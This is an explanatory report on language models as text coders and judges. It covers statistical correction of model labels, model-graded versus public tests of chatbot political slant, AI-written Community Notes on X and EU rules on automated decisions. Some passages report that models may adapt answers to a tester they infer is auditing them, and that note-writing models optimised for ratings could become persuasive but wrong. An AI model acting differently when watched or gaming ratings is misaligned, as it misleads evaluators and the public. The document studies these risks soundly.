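The model marked 155 of the 500 posts (31 per cent) as hate speech, and the human coders marked 115 (23 per cent). The model's figure is 8 points too high judged against the human labels, so the corrected share is 30 − 8 = 22 per cent. The model matches the human label on 88 per cent of the sample and has an F1 score of 0.78, which many researchers would accept. Without the correction, they would have reported over a third more hate speech than their coders' labels support.

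### How precise the corrected figure is

The corrected share is still an estimate, because a different random sample would give a slightly different correction. The standard error measures how much the result typically varies from sample to sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a formula for the standard error when the labels are yes-or-no.

 With *n* texts in the sample, the 2026 paper's formula reduces to this when the whole collection is much larger than the sample:

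standard error = √[(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²) ÷ *n*]

Here *a* is the share of sampled texts that only the model marked, and *b* is the share that only the people marked. In the example, *a* is 50 of 500, or 0.10, and *b* is 10 of 500, or 0.02. The standard error is therefore √[(0.12 − 0.0064) ÷ 500], or about 1.5 percentage points. It rises to about 1.6 if the 10,000 posts are a sample from a larger collection.

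The researcher could also ignore the model and report the human figure of 23 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 500), or about 1.9 points. To reduce the error to 1.5 points without the model, people would have to code about 780 posts in total. Using the model therefore saves them from coding some 280 posts, which is useful but far fewer than the 10,000 it labelled.

Treating the model's labels as correct gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 29 to 31 per cent, compared with 19 to 25 per cent after the correction. The uncorrected interval is much narrower, but it is misleading because it accounts for chance in which posts were chosen and not for the model's mistakes.

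The correction still works when the model is bad, but it is less precise. Suppose the model had wrongly marked 75 of the sampled posts and missed 35. The totals would still be 155 and 115 and the corrected share would still be 22 per cent, but the standard error would be about 2.1 points. The researcher would have done better to use the human codes alone.

Skipping a step of the procedure can also undo the correction. If the coders had seen the model's labels and accepted 30 of its 50 false alarms, they would have marked 145 posts, or 29 per cent. The correction would shrink to 2 points, and the estimate would be 28 per cent instead of 22. The same circularity raised GPT-4's score in Schroeder's experiment. If the coders had checked only the posts the model marked, they would have found the 50 false alarms but not the 10 posts it missed.

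### Correcting comparisons

Researchers usually want more than a single percentage, such as whether hate speech is more common among one party's supporters or rises before elections. Design-based supervised learning, a method Egami and colleagues developed, adjusts the labels before researchers make such comparisons. Texts outside the human sample keep the predicted label. For each text in the sample, the method subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by the text's chance of selection, and adds the result to the prediction.

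In the example, each post had a 5 per cent chance of selection, so each error in the sample represents 20 in the collection. The sample has 40 more false alarms than missed posts (50 against 10), which represents an excess of 800 posts in the collection. Subtracting these from the model's 3,000 leaves 2,200, or 22 per cent, as before. This method has the advantage of keeping corrections attached to particular posts, so if most of the false alarms came from supporters of party A, it would lower that party's figure more than the other's.

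Researchers can give some texts a higher chance of being selected for human coding, such as posts from a small party, as long as they know every text's chance and none is zero. The method fails if they simply pick texts that look interesting, because they then can't tell how many other texts each one represents.

Using human labels to correct a model's labels may leave a study without a clear result. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. In their tests, 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. When a false claim would have serious consequences, a small human sample can therefore be better than a huge set of uncorrected model labels.

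It is also unclear which correction works best with the few hundred expert labels that most projects can afford. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches and found a trade-off between removing bias and keeping estimates stable.

### Whose reading the correction restores

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they move the estimate towards the human coders' reading of the texts, including any mistakes. Törnberg's experts were less accurate than GPT-4 at guessing a politician's party. If their mistakes had favoured one party, using their labels to correct GPT-4's would have made the estimate worse.

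Pangakis and Wolken argue that automated coding must stay grounded in human judgement, while Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. Nakamura and colleagues seem right about individual labels, at least when the codebook is clear and the model is capable. But somebody still has to decide what the category means, and a sample coded by people who haven't seen the model's labels tests whether those labels follow that decision. The coders' labels deserve priority over the model's only to the extent that they follow it too.

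A good codebook doesn't settle disagreement over how to define a contested category. Suppose a second team uses a broader definition of hate speech and marks 35 per cent of the same 500 posts as hate speech. The model marked 31 per cent of them, so the correction now adds 4 points and the estimate becomes 34 per cent. The first team's estimate was 22 per cent, with a confidence interval of 19 to 25. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the disagreement over the definition, which changes the estimate more. Halterman and Keith accordingly limit their argument to tasks where a complete codebook gives each text one correct label, and exclude purely subjective ones.

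Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under the codebook. The lower end counts all the ambiguous texts as "no" and the upper end counts them all as "yes". If 8 per cent of the posts are ambiguous and the estimate of 22 per cent counts half of them as hate speech, the range runs from 18 to 26 per cent. Instead of having people review every post, researchers can use disagreement between several models to predict which ones are ambiguous, and check those predictions on a random sample. This method could miss ambiguous posts on which the models agree only because they share the same unstated definition.

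Such a range reflects doubts about how to apply one codebook, so the second team's 34 per cent still lies outside it. A researcher who expects readers to dispute the definition can have a separate team code the sample under each serious alternative and publish all the estimates. Each team's codes can correct the same 10,000 model labels, so the model does not need to label the collection again. A definition far from the one the model applied would give a less precise estimate, but readers could see how much the result depends on the definition.

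## Who judges whether a chatbot is politically slanted

Political scientists can check a model's labels against a sample that people have coded blind. Developers who test their own chatbots for political slant usually have another model grade the answers, while some academic researchers ask members of the public to judge them. People disagree about what counts as "politically slanted", so neither method can be checked against an agreed set of correct answers, and the two have produced very different results for some of the same companies' chatbots.

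### Models as graders

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a chatbot pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, is whether both requests got similar depth, engagement and evidence, so a chatbot that writes three paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other scores badly. The other two criteria are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the chatbot refuses to help.

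Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own, but it scored two rivals slightly above Anthropic's models, so it probably wasn't just favouring them. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and said that three outside organisations were helping with a broader review. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show much difference between Claude models.

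OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones.

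OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 per cent of responses were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal 1 per cent of the political ones.

OpenAI checked its grader using reference answers it had written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. This check can show whether the grader applies OpenAI's standard, but not whether anyone else would accept that standard. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the grader agreed with people.

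### Members of the public as judges

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations. The researchers scored each model by averaging participants' judgements of whether its answers were slanted and in which direction.

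Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, although Republicans thought it was stronger. The Democrats' view is especially informative because they had less reason to object to such a slant. Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest.

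The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. One Google model's answer about the death penalty gave strong arguments on both sides and included a statement that there was no consensus. Participants saw less slant in the neutral answers, rated them as better and were more willing to use the models that generated them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The neutral answers also used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, so the improvement may be due partly to a more cautious tone rather than a fairer choice of arguments.

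Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a later round, covering major models released by late summer 2025, the public rated all except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. They rated Grok as having the strongest slant, but a few months later Anthropic's test scored Grok 4 at 96 per cent for even-handedness.

Both results could be right, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's test mostly checks whether a chatbot helps both sides equally when each asks for help. Westwood's team asked one neutrally worded question and had people judge the answer. A chatbot could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it wrote equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but argued for abolition whenever someone simply asked about it.

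### Why consistent grading can be wrong

Anthropic's main evidence that its grader is reliable is that other models gave similar grades. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 94 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most pairs pass. The six chatbots averaged about 90 per cent for even-handedness. Two graders who each passed a random 90 per cent of pairs would both pass 81 per cent and both fail 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. Agreement of 92 per cent is only 10 points better than that.

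The remaining disagreement was partly about what "even-handed" means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked, or in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer. Claude marked both kinds of pair as failing, so Llama 4's low score depends partly on Claude's stricter reading of the instructions. That reading seems better, but the graders' overall agreement is not a reason to prefer it.

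*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of using models as judges, distinguishes the reliability of a measurement from its validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if the results reflect the concept it is supposed to measure. Random errors make a measurement unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Comparing one grader with another can miss systematic errors that both make.

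Suppose members of the public consider 40 of 100 answers slanted. Two model graders each flag only 15 answers, all among those 40, and 14 of the flagged answers are the same. The graders agree on 98 of the 100 answers, yet each misses 25 of the 40. A third grader trained on similar text might agree with them just as closely and miss mostly the same answers.

Some evidence suggests that models share such errors. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. Models that made the same errors when grading chatbots would label neutral answers as left-leaning and overlook an extreme right-wing slant, so shared errors don't necessarily make chatbots look less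 left-wing than they are.

Hall and his co-authors found that models' grades for political bias often differed from the public's. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average scores of three model judges with those of three people on 100 answers, using a scale from extreme left to extreme right. The correlation was 0.626, so the models' scores account for about 39 per cent of the variation in the human ones. The test was hard because the answers came from the part of the study where the model judges agreed with each other least, but a correlation of this size is still a weak basis for judging any single answer.

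Asking a model to judge may itself cause problems. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models on divisive questions. The models could give nuanced answers when they wrote freely, but tended to take a side when they had to judge between two positions.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking, including the person testing them for bias. If so, even a perfect grader would be assessing only the answers given to the tester, and other users could get different ones.

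### Checking a model grader

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, checked its grader more thoroughly. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade only other companies' models, so the grader never scored its own family. The researchers repeated the grading with a Chinese model, GLM-4.7, and hid the countries' names to see whether the scores changed. Two people also graded 50 pairs of answers without seeing the models' grades, and agreed with the main grader reasonably well. This last check was the smallest, and the only one that compared the grades with human judgement.

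*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use models as judges to answer when they report their results. The questions cover what the grading criteria miss, whose values the criteria embed, what harm wrong results could cause, and whether anyone should be evaluating the concept at all. Validity and reliability are separate questions, so people can't answer both by reporting high agreement between graders.

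Anthropic had already answered a fair number of these questions. It published its prompts and grading instructions, and acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give different results. Critics can therefore rerun the test with their own criteria. Publishing the original criteria doesn't make them valid, but it lets people dispute them, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had published only a score.

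### The case against human judges

Human graders are not obviously better than models. Those in Anthropic's exercise agreed with each other less often than the models did, and Chehbouni and colleagues point out that studies using human evaluators often give them vague criteria or none at all. Harrison reports that regularly running a survey as large as Westwood's would cost too much, whereas a developer can have a model grade thousands of answers before every release.

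A more serious objection is that people may call a correct answer slanted because they dislike it. Suppose a chatbot accurately reports that crime has fallen, and a third of participants rate the answer as biased. The survey would record a slant, and a developer who trained the chatbot on the results would make a correct answer vaguer. Hall accepts that neutrality and truth can conflict. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide.

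Westwood's team reduced the problem by choosing mostly questions that depend on values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, did the same, and also asked whether people on each side approve of an answer instead of whether it is slanted. They call an answer neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. For example, suppose answer A has approval scores of 0.80 and 0.50 from the two sides, B has 0.68 and 0.66, and C has 0.40 from both. C is the most balanced, but B is nearly as balanced and both sides prefer it to C, so B is the most neutral of the three.

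In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues, and the researchers grouped these raters by their position on each issue rather than by party. Answers with a paragraph for each side met the standard most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 per cent, and approval was less than 10 per cent lower than for answers that took the rater's own side. When GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama answered without special instructions, the liberal side approved of their answers more on average. Grok was the exception, with answers that leaned different ways on different issues.

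Even when a person judges the answers, a debatable rule can decide the result. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a Washington Post test based on Westwood's questions. A reporter recorded whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent. But the chatbots had to answer in 30 words or fewer, which leaves little room for two sides. OpenAI and Google also said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources. The reporter's scheme counts that answer as presenting both sides, although many people would not want a balanced answer to this question.

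The Post then had a small OpenAI model label repeated answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's 98 per cent of the time, which shows only that the model could apply the reporter's rule.

The verdicts on Grok show how much depends on the judge and the test, although the tests also used different versions of it.

| Test | Judge | Verdict on Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% even-handed, second of six |
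| Hall and co-authors, late summer 2025 | US public | Most left-leaning of the major models |
| Stray and colleagues | US public | No overall liberal lean |
| Washington Post | One reporter | Most right-leaning answers, but more left-leaning ones |

A developer could have a model grade everything, then correct its results using people's grades for a random sample, as political scientists do when they code texts. If Democrats and Republicans each graded the sample, the developer could publish a separate corrected figure based on each party's grades. This would cost less than a full survey and would not hide the parties' disagreement in an average.

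### US rules for buying "unbiased" AI

The US government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral, but it has not settled how to measure neutrality. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models bought by agencies to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas". The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies should apply these two principles.

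Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles. Vendors have to supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo suggests "testing prompt pairs", the kind of test Anthropic runs. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they should add the terms to existing contracts where feasible. The rules don't bind national security systems.

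Each agency decides for itself whether a model complies. The memo sets no pass mark, prescribes no test and does not require an independent evaluation, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) makes the department's version mandatory and leaves contracting officers to interpret how the letter affects contracts. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

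Under the neutrality principle, developers also must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. None of the tests described here measures intention. A left-leaning slant from a model's training text might be obvious to the public without breaking this part of the rule. If a vendor submits a score of 95 per cent from its own grader and a critic points to a survey in which both parties saw a slant, the contracting officer has to decide which counts, and the memo gives no guidance on how to do so.

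## Community Notes: models draft, people of opposed views decide

The US agencies that buy AI models have no rule for handling disputed judgements, but X has one for disputes about which posts are misleading. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

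Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In July 2025 X announced that AI systems could propose notes too, with the slogan "Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025). Only people's ratings count towards whether a note is displayed.

### How the scoring works

A rater can call a note helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system, which predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

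predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the positions of the rater (*f*ᵤ) and the note (*f*ₙ) on a viewpoint axis, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software estimates all the terms together from past ratings, without data on which party a rater supports. Two people who keep rating the same notes differently end up far apart on the axis. In practice, negative positions correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

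Only the helpfulness term counts towards whether a note is displayed. X's documentation has long given 0.40 as the standard threshold. In the made-up example below, 80 left-leaning raters (position −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (position +1) rate two notes. The overall average is 0.30, and no rater is unusually lenient or harsh.

| | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Simple average | Helpfulness term | Result |
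|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.25 | Not displayed |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Displayed |

For note A, *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ must satisfy 0.30 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1.00 for the left and 0.30 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.10 for the right. This gives *i*ₙ = 0.25 and *f*ₙ = −0.45, so the model attributes most of the left's enthusiasm to viewpoint. Both sides like note B moderately, so its viewpoint term is zero and the whole excess over 0.30 counts as helpfulness. Note A would win a simple vote because the left has more raters, but that advantage doesn't help it under this formula.

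The real calculation also pulls every helpfulness term towards zero, which has the most effect when a note has few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be displayed and five to be rejected. Otherwise it stays in "Needs More Ratings".

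### Li and colleagues' proposal

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argue that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. If so, models can write notes alongside people without weakening that trust, as long as only people rate them. Developers can also use the ratings to train the models. A program would learn to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and reward the writing model for raising it.

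The paper names four risks. Models optimized for high ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Human writers could lose interest, notes could converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and the volume of notes could overwhelm the raters. The paper's suggested remedies include having two AIs argue for and against a note in front of the rater, and reusing approved notes when the same claim reappears.

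X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. According to Miller and colleagues, a new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, at least 95 per cent of which must, for example, have working links. Its daily allowance then depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters accept minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. The writers choose from posts that users have flagged, either directly by requesting a note or indirectly, for example by asking Grok whether a post is true. Raters can see that an AI wrote the note.

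The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which uses versions of Grok. People still decide which of its notes X displays, but models make most of the earlier choices. In June 2026, the largest feed of flagged posts contained 682,889. A model that predicts whether a post will get a successful note kept 116,649 of them. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787, and other models rejected most of the drafts. Raters received notes on 8,981 posts, and X displayed notes on 946.

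A rater can't approve a note that a model has already discarded. The filter on that feed removed about a quarter of the posts on which X later displayed a human-written note. Those posts still got notes because human volunteers can write on any post, which is a good reason to keep the volunteers.

### How AI-written notes have done

AI took over much of the note writing within a year. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes displayed each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of displayed notes, according to Indicator, an online publication. In June the Community Writer alone wrote 52 per cent. X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

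Three studies compare how often X displayed AI-written and human-written notes: *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank; *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, by De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026); and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, by Li and Bakker (2026).

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
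| R Street Institute | All, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two rows make AI writers look much better, but AI writers choose posts where they are likely to succeed, because failures reduce their allowance. Li and Bakker, who built their own AI writer, avoided part of this problem by counting only human notes on posts their writer had also covered. But their comparison favours people, because two-thirds of the human notes on those posts came before the AI's, and they collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22).

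The fairest comparison uses only people who rated every note on a post. Among them, AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many notes would have qualified for display could easily have been due to chance. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the two ratings tied 71 per cent of the time. AI notes therefore seem about as good as human ones, or a little better, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the doubled success rate.

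Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but their detailed results are less even. When they sorted raters into three groups, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among left-leaning and neutral raters, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. When they instead treated viewpoint as a continuous scale, the coefficients imply that raters beyond about +0.55 preferred the human notes. De and colleagues class anyone beyond 0.5 as ideologically extreme, so these raters are a minority, but the system is supposed to seek their agreement.

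AI notes still did well on political subjects. R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI-written political notes and 5.7 per cent of human-written ones. Raters in Li and Bakker's study were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased. But they more often said an AI note was not needed (36.6 per cent of critical ratings, against 25.7 per cent for human notes), often because the model had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

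AI mostly speeds up the writing of notes rather than their rating. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. But the R Street Institute found that AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict and human notes 6.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Too many notes for the raters

Most notes never reach the public. In R Street Institute's data, 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes remained in "Needs More Ratings". Some had few ratings. X held back others that had many ratings, even mostly favourable ones, because the support came from one side.

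The R Street Institute estimates that if raters reviewed 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would display about 6,193 of them. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones that received a verdict, of which raters had accepted 88.8 per cent. That is doubtful, because volunteers choose what to rate and may skip notes they find weak or pointless.

AI writers do not seem to have overwhelmed the raters so far. The Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes in June 2026 but used only 22 per cent of ratings. R Street Institute calculates that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each displayed note, compared with 908 for people. The Community Writer uses fewer ratings partly because it withdraws notes that a model predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so the model's prediction replaces the raters' verdict on those notes.

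The R Street Institute would go further and add AI raters, trained to represent different political viewpoints, whose ratings would count for less than a person's. This would relieve the shortage but abandon the principle Li and colleagues rely on, that models write notes and people judge them. AI raters would learn from past ratings, so they would be least reliable on a new dispute, when nobody yet knows how the camps will divide.

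Asking volunteers to do more than rate notes has worked poorly. Since February 2026, X has also offered "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions made notes more helpful on average, yet X displayed only 1.8 per cent of the collaborative notes. Half attracted five raters or fewer, and only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version came back for the second. Grok adopted 37.7 per cent of criticisms of a note's sources but only 1.2 per cent of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. That may be sensible for a fact-check, but it means Grok decides which objections are factual.

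It is too early to say whether human writers are losing interest, as Li and colleagues feared. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month mostly fell during 2025, but AI writers arrived only in September of that year. Human output then stayed between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month until March 2026.

### Coordinated raters

Requiring both sides' support gives each side something close to a veto. Suppose 20 more right-leaning people join the raters of note B and all call it unhelpful. The right's average falls from 0.75 to 0.375, the helpfulness term falls to about 0.26, and the note disappears, although the 100 original raters still like it. The formula offers some protection if the newcomers reject nearly everything, because it discounts the scores of harsh raters. It offers much less if they rate normally until someone tells them which note to attack.

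Columbia Journalism Review describes such a campaign. The account Shadow of Ezra made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note correcting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals by this Telegram channel and another. Under the formula, the subscribers could have caused the change, though the timing doesn't prove that they did.

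X has some defences against manipulation. Contributors need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Under its published contributor rules, Community Notes ignores new raters until they have a record of at least ten ratings, and filters out those whose ratings consistently differ from the eventual results. Only ratings made before a note's first verdict count towards that record, so nobody can build one by copying known results. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model still gives all raters equal influence after accounting for viewpoint, and propose changing this to make manipulation harder.

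Manipulation is more likely to leave a misleading post without a note than to attach a false note to an accurate post, because the group would need raters whom the model places on both sides to get a false note published.

### Agreement and truth

The formula does not test whether a note is true, so both camps may like a false note, or one may reject a true one. The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That study was published in 2024, before AI writers were introduced, and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

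Agreement between camps is easier to defend as a rule for contested categories than as a test of truth. X does not have to settle what "misleading" means, because each side can apply its own definition and X acts only where the definitions lead to the same answer. Gallie's rival teams could name a champion the same way in years when both sets of supporters admired the same play, and leave the title vacant in other years.

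The drawback is that the system does least where people disagree most. This is tolerable for a note because the post stays up either way and readers can still judge it for themselves. A court or a welfare office often can't leave a case undecided, and whichever outcome it treats as the default will favour one side.

The rule also accounts only for disagreements that the axis captures. Suppose a post misdescribes a small religious group, and raters on both the left and the right share the misconception. Both sides would reject a correct note, and the system would treat the objections of the group's few members as ordinary variation between raters. Public ratings of chatbots' slant have the same limitation when researchers divide people into only two sides.

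### Would raters notice a false note?

Raters see a finished note before forming their own view, and the same arrangement led Schroeder's crowd workers to adopt GPT-4's labels. AI notes also look well researched. Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer than the human ones, linked to more sources, and more often cited outlets with good reputations for accuracy. If raters take these features as proof of accuracy, a false note with respectable links could win support from both camps, since both would be making the same mistake. Training on the ratings would then teach the models to produce more such notes.

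Raters do reject some AI notes, but they can make their most common complaint, that a note isn't needed, after reading only the post. To find out that a source doesn't support a note, they would have to open the link and read it, and the ratings don't show how many people do. On 42 per cent of posts with a displayed note, there were no competing human notes. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, but it could equally mean that they saw a plausible note and moved on, or never saw the post.

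None of these studies of AI-written notes had experts check whether the notes were accurate. Experts could check a random sample of displayed notes without knowing who wrote them or how they were rated. Researchers could then compare the error rates of AI and human notes with similar helpfulness scores. If the AI notes contained more errors at the same score, raters would be giving them too much credit for their polish. Repeating the check each year would show whether training on ratings was making the problem worse.

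### Effects on the spread of misleading posts

Displayed notes reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. They also cite Yuwei Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

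A note can't undo the sharing that happened before it appeared. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note and already has 700 when X displays one. Cutting the remaining 300 by 46 per cent prevents 138 reposts, or about 14 per cent of the total. If the note had appeared after 200 reposts, it would have prevented 368. AI writers could therefore prevent more reposts by drafting notes sooner, but only if enough people on both sides rate the notes while the post is still spreading.

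## Laws that require a human decision, and the arguments for and against them

A bank or a welfare office has to decide every case, whereas X can leave a post without a note. The European Union and the United Kingdom both limit how far organisations can leave such decisions to software. The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of many AI systems from December 2027.

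### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice called this a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. The rule covers any automated processing of personal data, so it can apply to a simple points formula as well as to a language model. It doesn't stop a political scientist from having a model code news reports, because the codes aren't used to make decisions about the people in the reports.

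An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

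A person can therefore review cases either before the decision or after it. If someone properly reviews every case beforehand, the decision isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does, but an exception applies, a person may look only at the cases in which somebody complains. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people and 10 of them ask for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 90 errors in place. Reviewing every case first could catch all 100, but only if the reviewers examine each case properly.

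### The SCHUFA judgment

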